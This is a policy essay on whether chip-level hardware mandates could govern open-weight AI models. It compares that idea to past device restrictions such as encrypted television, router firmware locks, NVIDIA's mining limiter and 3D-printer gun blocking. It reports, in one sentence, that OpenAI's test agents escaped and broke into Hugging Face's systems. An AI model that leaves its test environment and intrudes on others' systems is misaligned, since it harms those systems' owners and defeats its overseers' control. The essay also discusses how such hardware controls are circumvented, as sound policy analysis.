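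The developer has to trust the chip's manufacturer to protect the keys. A regulator would also have to trust the developer never to release an unencrypted copy and to keep thieves from taking one. Other computing is little affected, because the chip still runs other programs and unencrypted models. The slowdown for protected models can be small too. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that NVIDIA-style confidential computing, which encrypts data passing between the main processor and the GPU, slowed an 8-billion-weight Llama model by less than 7% and a 70-billion-weight one by almost nothing. The slowdown is larger on devices without such support. *Amulet* (2025), which disguises the weights so that an ordinary GPU can process them, took up to 4.8 times as long as unprotected inference.

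This design can control a model more precisely than the other designs can, but it fails completely once an unencrypted copy is public, so it could do nothing about the open models people already have. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges a similar condition. Its mechanisms could govern widespread use of the most advanced models if those models never left approved chips.

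A model released this way is also not open-weight in the usual sense. People can download it and run it on the right hardware, but they cannot read the weights, move them to another kind of chip or alter them freely. To rely on encrypted weights, a government would first have to persuade or compel developers to stop publishing unencrypted ones. Most of the control would come from developers withholding the unencrypted weights, while the chip would allow them to keep distributing the model.

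### Downloadable but locked

Supporters can reply that this is a good compromise. A hospital could run a locked model on its own machines and keep patients' records in the building, while the developer would know that the model still had its safeguards. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a similar arrangement between countries, called "controlled deployment". A country would receive a model on chips in its own territory and could use it privately. The developer could not later withdraw access. In return, the country could not modify the model or pass it on.

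Parts of this category already exist as products. Microsoft's Azure Confidential VMs and Google Cloud Confidential Computing, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* cites, let a company run a model on a cloud operator's machines while hiding the model from the operator. Protecting a model on rented machines is not quite the same as selling a locked file to the public. A start-up called Taalas goes further by building the weights into the chip itself. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), its chips serve each user about 17,000 tokens a second, roughly ten times as fast as a GPU, but each chip can run only the model built into it.

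Locked files for ordinary computers are less developed. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes licences that tie weights to one device and describes the idea as new. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (2026) says the field still lacks a protection that binds a model to a device, prevents copying and works on unmodified standard hardware.

The compromise also gives up much of what people value in open models. Outside researchers could test a locked model's answers but not examine its weights, and users could fine-tune it only if the developer provided a way to do so. These limits are a problem for Gomes's argument that hardware controls would make open release safer without restricting what people build or how they deploy it. One of Gomes's three starting rules would tie the most capable models to approved installations to prevent unauthorized copying.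 Such a model hardly fits Gomes's own definition of open-weight, which includes adaptation by third parties. The other two rules, which require regular compliance checks and records of large training runs, fit the definition better because they would leave the weights readable.

### Proof for people who want to give it

Remote attestation works best when a machine's owner wants to convince someone else of what it is running. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the usual case, in which a user checks an enclave before using the model inside it. A provider accused of substituting a cheaper model could let its customers make the same check. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) notes that customers then have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider.

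A company could also use attestation to satisfy a regulator. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that customers could prove facts about their work without handing over their code or data. But *AEX* (2026) explains that an attestation identifies the measured code and environment, and identifies the model only indirectly unless the software links the two. If the measured code is an inference program that will load any model file, the attestation doesn't show which one it loaded.

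*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did not yet sell the strongest version, a certificate linking each answer to the weights that produced it. Of the 20 ways of governing inference it reviewed, 15 already had some commercial basis, but the readiness ratings assumed that the company would cooperate. None of the 20 was adequate against a highly capable state running its own models. The ratings did not cover people who run open weights on their own hardware.

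Those people can choose not to attest. A regulator could infer very little from their silence, because most computers never attest to anything. Silence would be informative only if the law required nearly everyone else to report, or if the owner needed something, such as a new licence for the chip or time on a rented cluster, from a party that insisted on an attestation.

### When the owner has the chip

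Researchers have broken some trusted hardware when they had physical access to it. The manufacturers say, in effect, that they designed these products for a different situation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* says that designs have moved towards protecting cloud computing with very little loss of speed, even where that meant giving up resistance to physical attack. It describes the Azure and Google products as joint efforts by hardware makers and cloud operators, with the operator responsible for the building that houses the hardware. The industry's Confidential Computing Consortium has also published limitations, including one cited in Ansari's April paper, that the owner has to replace a chip if a cryptographic method built into it becomes obsolete.

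This position is reasonable for cloud computing, because the operator has a reputation to protect, controls who enters its data centres and would lose customers if it attacked their machines. A mandate aimed at open-weight models would demand more of the hardware, because the person it restricted would have the chip at home or in a private building for years.

Petrie and Aarne describe two versions of the flexHEG enclosure. The simpler one would show visible evidence if anybody opened it, and they think a basic form could be ready within one to three years. The stronger one would permanently disable the chip when it detected an intrusion. Ansari argues that visible evidence is the right standard for treaties, as with nuclear seals and inspections, because no enclosure is certain to keep a determined state out. But this evidence is useful only if somebody checks for it, and inspectors can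 visit a few hundred large data centres much more easily than every office with a rack of GPUs.

The harm from one successful attack would also depend on the design. Physically removing a usage limit from one chip would leave the limits on other chips in place. But if somebody extracted an encrypted model from one chip, they could post the unencrypted weights online, where anyone could download them and run them on any hardware with enough memory. A developer who relied on encryption to control a dangerous model would need every chip that held it to stay secure for as long as the model remained dangerous.

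## How much use would escape a chip mandate, and how much is too much?

A mandate on data-centre chips would miss much of the private use of open-weight models, because laptops, home graphics cards and ordinary server processors can run all but the largest. The mandate could still cover most large-scale services and nearly all training of big models. Whether that is enough depends on which harm a government wants to prevent. A rule that stops 99.9% of people could make petty fraud much rarer but do little to prevent an attack that only has to succeed once.

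### How big a machine does a model need?

Two simple estimates show what hardware can run a given model. One is the memory that the weights occupy:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers often publish weights at 16 bits each. Users can round them to 4 bits, which cuts memory use to a quarter and usually reduces quality only slightly.

The other estimate is the highest speed at which the model can write. A processor has to read every weight it uses from memory each time it produces a token, so:

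tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a processor can read from its memory in a second. In the simplest models, the processor uses all the weights for every token. Most of the largest models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their weights for any one token. The whole model still has to fit in memory, but the processor reads only the weights it uses for that token.

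| Model, at 4 bits per weight | Memory for the weights | Read per token | Machine | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 4 GB | 4 GB | Laptop that reads 90 GB a second | 22 tokens a second |
| 70 billion weights | 35 GB | 35 GB | Small desktop with 128 GB that reads 273 GB a second | 8 tokens a second |
| 1 trillion weights, 32 billion active | 500 GB | 16 GB | Server with 768 GB that reads 400 GB a second | 25 tokens a second |

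Real machines run below these ceilings and need some extra memory for the text the model is working on. But people read at roughly five tokens a second, so all three machines would be fast enough, or nearly fast enough, for a private conversation.

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B are the size of the smallest model in the table, and either fits on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B is the size of the middle model. It is slightly too big for NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card with 32 GB of memory, but it fits on NVIDIA's DGX Spark, the small desktop in the table.

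Those Llama models date from 2024, and newer ones do more with less memory. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 31B as an April 2026 release. That model needs about 15.5 GB. The RTX 5090 reads nearly 1,800 GB a second, so it can generate at most about 115 tokens a second with that model.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, also from April 2026, has a trillion weights, 32 billion of them active. It can run without a GPU because server processors with twelve memory channels, such as AMD's EPYC 9004 series, can read ordinary memory at about 460 GB a second. On Epoch AI's index of overall capability, K2.6 scored 151.6 and GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship in August 2025, scored 150.0, which is a tie given the margins of error. So somebody with a well-equipped server and no AI chip can privately run a model about as good as the frontier models of sixteen months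 ago.

The strongest open-weight models of late 2026 are harder to run at home. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them for each token. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives its size as 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits or 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, and says it is practically impossible to run on one machine with consumer graphics cards. Holding the 4-bit version would take at least ten of NVIDIA's H200 data-centre chips. A server with 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory could also hold it, but reading memory at 400 GB a second, it would write fewer than eight tokens a second.

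A patient owner could even leave the weights on disk. A fast drive reads perhaps 10 GB a second, so each token would take about five seconds and a 1,000-token answer nearly an hour and a half. That is too slow for conversation, but as with GNU Radio's 40-hour recordings, it might be good enough for someone who needed only one result.

### What still needs a data centre

Serving the public takes far more hardware than private use. At 25 tokens a second, one server produces about 2.2 million tokens a day, so giving a million people 10,000 tokens each per day would take some 4,600 servers. Data-centre GPUs do this much more cheaply, partly because they can read a weight once and use it for many customers' answers at the same time. The speed ceiling applies to a single answer, not to a whole batch. Even testers use data-centre GPUs. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran GLM-5.2,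 a Chinese open-weight model, on H200, B200 and B300 GPUs in the cloud for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

Long autonomous tasks also use a lot of tokens. In tests reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models up to 100 million tokens to attack a simulated company network. Writing that many at 25 tokens a second would take 46 days. A real attempt would probably be quicker, since much of the total is likely to be text that the model reads, which processors can take in faster because they handle it in bulk. Still, a single home server would be poorly suited to running dozens of such attacks. Rented computing is much better suited, and AISI put the cost of a full run with GLM-5.2 at only about $46.

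Training is the work that depends most on data-centre chips. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, the predecessor of K2.6. A home graphics card doing 200 trillion operations a second would take about 900 years to do that many. Ten thousand data-centre chips, each five times as fast as the card, would take about a week at full speed.

Fine-tuning takes much less computation. At about six operations per weight for each token, fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight model on a million tokens takes 4.8 × 10¹⁶ operations, or about four minutes on the same home card. A mandate could make new open-weight models harder to create but have little effect on how people modify the ones they already have.

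### Chips that the rule would not cover

A mandate would normally apply only to new chips, and many older ones are already in use. In October 2025 NVIDIA's Jensen Huang said the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs in four quarters, counting the two halves of each package separately, after selling four million of the earlier Hopper generation. The FCC worried about older television receivers when manufacturers had made only about 700,000 of them.

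Chips sold before the mandate would quickly become a smaller share of the world's AI computing power. If the total doubled every year, they would account for half of it after one year and a sixteenth after four. This decline would matter for training, where developers need the newest chips to keep up, but much less for private use, because an old chip can still run any model that fits in its memory.

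Consumer processors are a bigger gap. Manufacturers sell roughly a quarter of a billion personal computers a year, and Huizenga's amendment excludes central processors and graphics cards sold for home computers. A stricter law could include them, but it would be hard to decide which ones to cover. The FCC could single out the few PCs that had a digital television tuner, but a PC needs no extra part to run a language model.

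The exemption for home hardware also matters more as small models improve. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer GPUs matched frontier performance within a year.

Chinese chips are also outside direct US control. Jeffrey Kessler, a US Commerce Department official, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that the company planned to make about 600,000 units of its leading chip in 2026. These figures are old, and the second is only a plan. Either amount is small beside NVIDIA's output but still plenty for inference. If each copy of a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro needs ten chips with the H200's memory, 200,000 such chips would hold 20,000 copies.

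### How far behind are open-weight models?

Anything open-weight models can do could escape a chip mandate. Most recent measurements put the best of these models three to eight months behind the best closed models.

The newest comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), uses a single index of benchmark scores. It measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, but was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

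Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used a different measure, the length of the tasks that models can complete, and put the gap at 4.4 months. At any given time, the best closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open ones.

Other tests show a wider gap. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions. Developers of open-weight models may be tuning them, deliberately or not, to the questions they can see, in which case the larger figure is a better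 guide to unfamiliar work. But the models are clearly useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth in revenue.

For hacking, AISI measured a gap of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model by October, six to seven months behind. The two estimates used different tests, so they don't show that the gap widened again.

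AISI treats the gap as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. A chip mandate might extend that time for models too large to run on other hardware. But if small models keep catching up within a year, defenders might have up to twelve months instead of four to seven before the same abilities are available on a home graphics card.

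### The darknet argument

In his 2002 slides for the FCC, Blossom claimed that one non-compliant receiver would compromise the whole flag system. He cited a Microsoft paper in support, *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, by Biddle, England and two colleagues. They had presented it at a workshop on digital rights management, according to LWN's *Microsoft examines the Darknet*. They used "darknet" to mean all the ways people share copies, from file-sharing networks to discs passed between friends.

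The argument assumes that some users of any widely distributed work will have it in a form they can copy, that people will copy a work if they can and if it interests them, and that fast connections link these people. So protecting most machines achieves little, because one expert's unprotected copy can reach everybody else. Closing the big public networks would not end the copying, because students and families would still share within small groups, and some people belong to several groups, so copies could pass between them.

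Biddle and colleagues also considered laws that would require computers to look for a hidden mark in films and music, and thought such laws would fail. Nobody would choose to buy a device with a detector, because it is less useful to its owner than one without. Users could replace a software detector with other software. Biddle and colleagues expected a hardware detector to be ineffective within days, while owners would expect to keep the machine for years.

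The FCC's "speed bump" answer is compatible with this argument because it addresses a different question. The Microsoft engineers asked whether a protected film would become available to anyone who wanted it, while the FCC asked whether the flag would deter enough viewers for studios to keep supplying programmes.

The darknet argument applies very well to AI weights, because the developer publishes the file and nobody has to break a protection. It applies less well to the chips. Biddle and colleagues wrote that a darknet needs a way to introduce works, a network to carry them, storage, a search tool and devices to play them on. They could take the playing devices for granted because any PC could play a song, but machines that can run a 1.4-terabyte model at a useful speed are scarce and expensive. If somebody disables a usage limit on one rack of GPUs, other people can't copy that rack over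 a network as they could a file.

However, a method of disabling the limit could spread. The engineers described a system as weak if it was "break-once, break everywhere", meaning that what somebody learned by breaking one copy would break all the others. A chip limit might have this weakness if a million chips shared a flaw in their firmware, but it would not if removing the limit required laboratory work on each chip.

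The results of running a model can also spread. A model on one uncontrolled machine could write a small program that exploits a security hole, and anyone could copy that program. The machine's owner could also sell the model's answers over the internet to thousands of people who lacked suitable hardware. So one non-compliant machine may be enough to cause some harms.

### A thousandfold reduction and an 88% chance of failure

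Suppose a million people would misuse a model in some minor way, and a mandate stops all but 1,000 of them, or 99.9%. If everyone does the same amount of harm, the total falls a thousandfold. The people who get through may well be the most determined, but even if each does ten times as much harm as the average person, the total still falls a hundredfold. A mandate could therefore be very successful against this kind of harm even if some people evade it.

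Now suppose that 20 capable groups want to carry out a disastrous attack, and each has a 10% chance of getting past the mandate. Each group fails with a probability of 0.9, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

The mandate has a 90% chance of stopping each group, but an 88% chance of failing to prevent the disaster. To bring the chance of failure below 5%, it would have to limit each group's chance of getting past it to about 0.25%.

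The calculation assumes the groups succeed or fail independently. If the first to succeed publishes its method, all 20 may get around the mandate. The 10% figure also overstates the mandate's effectiveness if the model fits on hardware the rule does not cover, since a capable group could buy that hardware.

The mandate still has some value against capable attackers. Without it, perhaps all 20 would have succeeded, whereas with it the expected number is two. Whether two is too many depends mainly on how much damage one success can do. Preventing 18 successes is a large benefit if each would shut down one company's computers for a week, but two are far too many if a single success could kill a great many people.

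### Which harms are of which kind?

Scams, fraud and fake sexual images are mostly widespread harms, in which the total matters more than any single case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this kind of misuse as well documented but says that systematic data on how common and severe it is are limited. Without such data, a government could not easily tell whether a mandate had reduced the misuse.

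Much of this misuse also needs very little computing. A laptop producing 22 tokens a second could write about 9,500 messages of 200 tokens in a day. A leaky chip mandate would work best against widespread petty misuse, but small models are enough for that misuse, and they run on hardware that a rule for data-centre chips would not cover. The largest models need data-centre chips, but the attackers who would benefit most from those models are also most able to obtain uncontrolled hardware.

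Biological weapons are the clearest case where one successful attack could be too many. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the US models it tested. The test measured whether the model complied, not whether its answers were correct, so it is only weak evidence of how much the model would help somebody build a weapon.

Hacking can cause either kind of harm. Many small thefts add up, but one attack on a hospital or a power company could be serious by itself. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 in July 2026 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In one of ten attempts, the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, released a month earlier, and 28.5 for the strongest US models. The institutes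 concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once it had access to the network. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and nothing happened when the model set off an alert.

Kimi K3 did worse at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of flaws in other software. In 41 tasks, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome. The strongest closed models did so in 20 tasks on average, with their outer safeguards switched off.

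### How much do open-weight models add?

The harm that matters for policy is the harm open-weight models add beyond what attackers could already do with closed models, ordinary hacking tools and their own skill. People disagree sharply about how much these models add. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which reports his warning, replies that the alarm may exceed the threat, noting that Kimi K3 failed to run arbitrary code in any of the 41 tasks.

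That reassurance was soon out of date. By late October Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the updates. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and the exploits needed only one click from a victim. The two results came from different tasks and budgets, so they don't measure progress exactly, but they make it hard to argue that open-weight models cannot write serious exploits.

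Brockman's company competes with Z.ai, so he had a commercial reason to emphasise the danger. But developers of open-weight models have also taken it seriously. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights because of the hacking risk, and Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

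Open-weight models also help defenders, which makes their net effect harder to judge. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes how Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself after OpenAI's test agents escaped and broke into its systems. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that assesses AI risks, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

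Papadatos's point is strong for hospitals and other organisations that update slowly, but weaker for a company like Hugging Face, which has its own engineers and can respond within hours. The mandate's design also matters. A chip that blocked unapproved models would have stopped Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 unless somebody had approved the model in time, while a limit on total computing would probably have allowed a short defensive job.

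## How have other mandates on modifiable devices fared?

Attempts to restrict modifiable devices seem to work best when the device needs a secret key to do its job, and worst when owners can do the same job with different software. The broadcast flag rule is not evidence for this, because a court struck it down before it took effect. Four later cases are better evidence, although only the rules for Wi-Fi routers are a legal mandate already in force. Broadcasters encrypted television and NVIDIA limited cryptocurrency mining voluntarily, and the first laws on 3D printers do not restrict sales yet.

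| Case | Who has to comply | Does the function need a secret? | Unrestricted substitutes | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted television (ATSC 3.0) | Receiver makers, through private licences | Yes, a decryption key | Older unencrypted broadcasts, while they last | Large manufacturers comply; some independent receivers cannot show encrypted channels |
| Wi-Fi routers | Manufacturers, under FCC rules | No | Older routers and models that accept open firmware | At least one company locked everything, then agreed to work on reopening its routers |
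| NVIDIA's mining limit | Nobody; NVIDIA acted voluntarily | No | Older cards, rival cards and other currencies | Miners regained full speed in about 15 months |
| 3D printers | Sellers in New York and California | No | Existing and home-built printers | Two laws passed, with no sales restrictions before about 2029 |

### Encrypted television

ATSC 3.0, marketed as NextGen TV, is the successor to the television standard that GNU Radio's developers decoded in 2003. The FCC authorised its voluntary use in 2017, but with few exceptions, stations that adopted it also had to keep broadcasting in the older format. Many stations chose to encrypt the new signals, although the FCC did not require it, under a scheme run by the ATSC 3.0 Security Authority (A3SA), a private body backed by broadcasters. The FCC had decided against encryption in 2003.

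A receiver demodulates an encrypted channel much as it would any other, but it needs a key to display the result, and only approved products get keys. Lon.TV, a video blog critical of the scheme, explains that a device may therefore receive ATSC 3.0 and still be unable to show a protected channel. Many approved devices also need an internet connection to decrypt broadcasts that arrive through an aerial.

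This is a much bigger obstacle for open source developers than the broadcast flag was, because publishing a key with their code would give it to every user.

Independent manufacturers have trouble even when they want to comply. SiliconDust makes the HDHomeRun, a box that receives television and sends it over a home network to phones, computers and other players. A reply in the SiliconDust forum's *Encryption* (2026) thread says that the box has to leave the programme encrypted, so each player must decrypt it. The reply adds that A3SA has no solution for some of these players, although they can all play Netflix.

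A3SA says the "vast majority" of the 18.5 million NextGen TV devices sold can decrypt the broadcasts, according to TV Tech's *A3SA* (2026). Broadcasters are also promoting receivers that cost $60 or less. These are good answers to the worry that ordinary viewers will lose free television, but they do not help someone who wants to write receiver software or change how a receiver works. TV Tech also reports that Public Knowledge, a consumer group, objects to the whole idea of "license-controlled access".

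The two sides also disagree about whether encryption is needed. Broadcasters cited a US government report on piracy in a letter to the FCC. Lon.TV replies in *ATSC 3.0 Update* (2026) that the report is mostly about live sports and worldwide piracy, and contains no evidence that anyone is stealing broadcast signals. In 2003, the FCC similarly could not show that studios would withhold programmes without the flag.

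The argument turned to public safety in 2026. Weigel Broadcasting, a station owner, said that NextGen TV threatened emergency alerts, and A3SA blamed how two devices had implemented the protection (Winslow 2026, *A3SA Disputes Weigel Assertions that NextGen TV Threatens EAS*). SiliconDust then asked broadcasters to turn off encryption at least a week before a nationwide alert test, and argued in a letter to the FCC that stations had the time and ability to do so (Kurz 2026, *SiliconDust Continues Push for Dropping 3.0 Encryption During Nationwide EAS Test*). The AWARN Alliance, an emergency-alerting group, called the request inappropriate (Kurz 2026, *AWARN*). Three services dropped encryption for the test, but most did not, according to Radio & Television Business Report's *Silicondust* (2026).

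The FCC could still change the arrangement. In a notice it voted on in October 2025, it asked whether the encryption complied with the Communications Act and whether the agency should regulate the encryption instead of leaving control to A3SA. Lon.TV's *The FCC Vote on ATSC 3.0 Opens a New Comment Period* adds that the agency asked about privacy and fair use, the right to use copyrighted material in some ways without permission. Kurz (2026) wrote in *Will FreeCast Announcement Muddy the ATSC 3.0 R&O Waters?* that the FCC was still considering its next move in August 2026. The letters about the alert test continued into November.

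Two other parts of the same proceeding could matter more than the questions about encryption. According to *FCC Tees Up Next Gen TV Transition for October Open Meeting*, a law firm's summary of the draft notice, the FCC proposed to let stations stop broadcasting in the older format and asked whether every new television should have to receive ATSC 3.0. If the FCC made both changes without restricting encryption, viewers would lose the unencrypted substitute, and manufacturers would need A3SA's approval to sell a television that could show the encrypted channels. A private licence would then have much of the effect of a robustness mandate, even though no law imposed one.

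### Wi-Fi routers

Some 5 GHz Wi-Fi channels overlap with frequencies used by weather radars near airports, so the FCC requires routers that use those channels to listen for radar pulses and switch channels when they detect any. The FCC traced many cases of interference to people who had changed their equipment's software settings. In 2014 it required manufacturers to secure 5 GHz devices so that outsiders could not reprogram them to transmit on unapproved frequencies or at unapproved power levels.

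As written, this robustness requirement was stricter than the broadcast flag's, because it had no ordinary-user standard. But the compliance requirement covered only how the radio transmitted. The FCC had no interest in what websites people visited or which programs ran on the router.

Manufacturers had a reason to lock more of a router's software than the FCC wanted. A home router typically keeps its radio settings in the same firmware as everything else, and some owners replace that firmware with free alternatives such as OpenWrt or DD-WRT to get extra features or longer security support. The cheapest way to protect the radio settings is to make the router reject any firmware the manufacturer hasn't signed, which also blocks these alternatives. The FCC made this more likely in 2015 when it issued guidance asking manufacturers how they prevented owners from installing third-party firmware,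 with DD-WRT named as an example. After protests, the FCC rewrote the guidance that November and said it did not intend to ban open source firmware.

TP-Link, a large router maker, started locking the firmware on its US models anyway. In August 2016 it settled with the FCC over a different problem. Some of its routers had a menu that let users choose another country's settings and so exceed US power limits on the 2.4 GHz band. TP-Link agreed to pay $200,000 and to work with open source developers and chip manufacturers on allowing third-party firmware.

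Other products showed that this combination was possible. Linksys said in 2016 that it would keep its WRT routers open by storing the radio limits separately from the software that owners could replace. In 2024 OpenWrt's developers and the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, released the OpenWrt One, a router that passed the FCC's tests and lets its owner install different software.

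This is the best evidence that a robustness mandate can coexist with open software. It worked because engineers could separate the restricted function from the rest of the machine. A location check on an AI chip might work similarly, with a small locked part that signs messages while the driver stays open. A rule about which models a chip may run would be much harder to confine to a small part of the chip, because running a forbidden model uses the same arithmetic that the owner bought the chip to do.

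Radio rules are also easier to enforce after the fact. An investigator with an antenna can trace an illegal transmission to a building, even if the owner has replaced all the router's software. Running a model privately produces no comparable signal to trace. The router case is therefore better evidence of whether a lock can be narrow than of whether it can stop a determined owner. The settlement also does not show how much the 2014 rules reduced interference.

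### NVIDIA's limit on mining

NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining most closely resembles a restriction on AI chips, because the company tried to make its own graphics cards detect and slow down one kind of work. In early 2021, there were too few cards for gamers because people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that rewarded computers for performing a repetitive calculation. NVIDIA announced in February that its new GeForce RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed.

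The company said the limit was more than a driver setting, because the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would authenticate one another to stop users from simply removing it. In May 2021 it extended the limit to new versions of other cards. It also sold separate chips for mining, so besides wanting to help gamers, it had a commercial reason to separate them from miners.

The limit began to fail almost immediately. In March 2021 NVIDIA released a test driver that accidentally removed it from some cards. By August independent mining programs could reach roughly 70% of the limited cards' full mining speed, and by May 2022 developers had restored full speed. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, so nobody found out whether NVIDIA could have made a lasting repair.

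Miners did not need a secret, because Ethereum's calculation was public and any program that performed it correctly would earn the reward. They could also buy cards made before the limit, use a rival manufacturer's cards or mine another currency that the detector did not target. Once somebody had written a program that avoided the slowdown, other miners could download it, a weakness that the Microsoft engineers called "break-once, break everywhere".

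Ethereum mining should have been easier to recognise than a dangerous AI model. Every miner had to perform the same calculation for the network to accept the result, and that calculation used memory in a distinctive way. A dangerous model may do the same arithmetic as a harmless one. If NVIDIA struggled to keep one well-known calculation slow on chips it had designed, a regulator should expect more trouble with thousands of models.

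However, this comparison may understate how well a legal mandate would work. NVIDIA was trying to discourage miners, and a slowdown of a few months might have helped some gamers, though cards remained scarce and expensive through 2021. A government could require stronger hardware and punish companies that sold ways around it. Miners also had an unusually direct incentive, since doubling a card's speed roughly doubled what they earned from it. A person who only wants a private conversation with an unrestricted model might not make the same effort, but a criminal group might.

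### 3D printers that refuse to make guns

In 2026 New York and California passed laws that could require 3D printers to refuse to make gun parts. According to *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026), about a third of US states already restricted home-made guns without serial numbers. The new laws regulate the equipment instead of the people who use it.

3D printing starts with a design file. A program called a slicer divides the design into thin layers and turns them into a list of movements, usually in a format called G-code. The printer follows the list "with no overall idea of what it is printing", as EFF's *Print Blocking Won't Work* (2026) puts it. A blocking system would compare each job with a library of gun designs and reject anything too similar, according to Fortune (2026). The check could run in the slicer, which has the whole design, or in the printer's firmware,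 which may have only the movements.

New York's law covers additive 3D printers and computer-controlled machines that cut objects out of solid material. The definition of blocking technology in the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) requires measures "capable of ensuring" that no job runs until an algorithm has cleared the file. The law leaves the level of robustness to an expert working group, which must recommend safeguards "to reduce the risk of circumvention".

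The working group has 90 days to convene and a year to report. The state then has nine months to write rules, and the sales ban starts a year after that. If everyone used all the time allowed, the ban would start about three years after the law's effective date, around the middle of 2029. If the group decides that blocking is not technically feasible, the state doesn't have to write any rules until the group changes its mind.

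New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) bans anyone from selling or delivering a printer without blocking technology. The attorney general can sue to stop violations, and members of the gun industry face a penalty of $5,000 for each product they sell unlawfully. A business with both state and federal gun licences can ask for permission to buy an unrestricted printer. Neither section makes it an offence for an owner to change a printer's firmware at home.

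California took a less direct route with AB 2047, which became law on 26 September 2026. CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) gives the final text and earlier versions. The sales ban can't start until ASTM International, a private standards body, publishes a standard showing that blocking is feasible. The state's Department of Justice then has up to two years to set minimum performance requirements, and the ban begins a year later. If the department found a suitable standard at its first check in July 2027 and took the full two years, the ban would start in July 2030. If there is still no standard in July 2029, the department can stop looking, and the ban may never start.

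### How legislators lowered the standard

The history of these bills resembles the FCC's retreat from expert-level robustness in 2003. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2321* (2026) had the toughest wording. It required blocking features that "a user with significant technical skill" could not defeat. A company that sold a non-compliant printer would have committed a felony, with a fine of up to $15,000. BillTrack50 (2026) lists the bill as dead on 12 March.

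California's bill started with a similar standard. EFF reports that it required "effectively" stopping a technically skilled user, until legislators changed this to substantially reducing the likelihood of "foreseeable circumvention attempts". The final law has neither phrase and leaves the Department of Justice to set the standard.

Legislators also dropped a proposed criminal offence from the enacted text. Earlier versions would have punished people who knowingly disabled the blocking technology to make firearms, and people who distributed or sold modified printers. Later drafts limited the second part to people who intended to help others make guns illegally. In April, EFF had argued that the offence would effectively criminalise any third-party open source firmware. Making guns illegally remains a crime under existing law. The enacted text also omits the civil penalties in earlier drafts,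 so the new sections forbid non-compliant sales without setting a specific penalty.

These changes leave open the question that GNU Radio raised. Many home 3D printers run open source firmware such as Marlin, which users can read, change and reinstall. Marlin's developers could add a gun check, but users could delete it. If California's eventual standard allows this, a manufacturer might sell a printer with a compliant version of Marlin and let owners replace it. If the standard requires the check to survive new firmware, the manufacturer would probably have to lock the printer.

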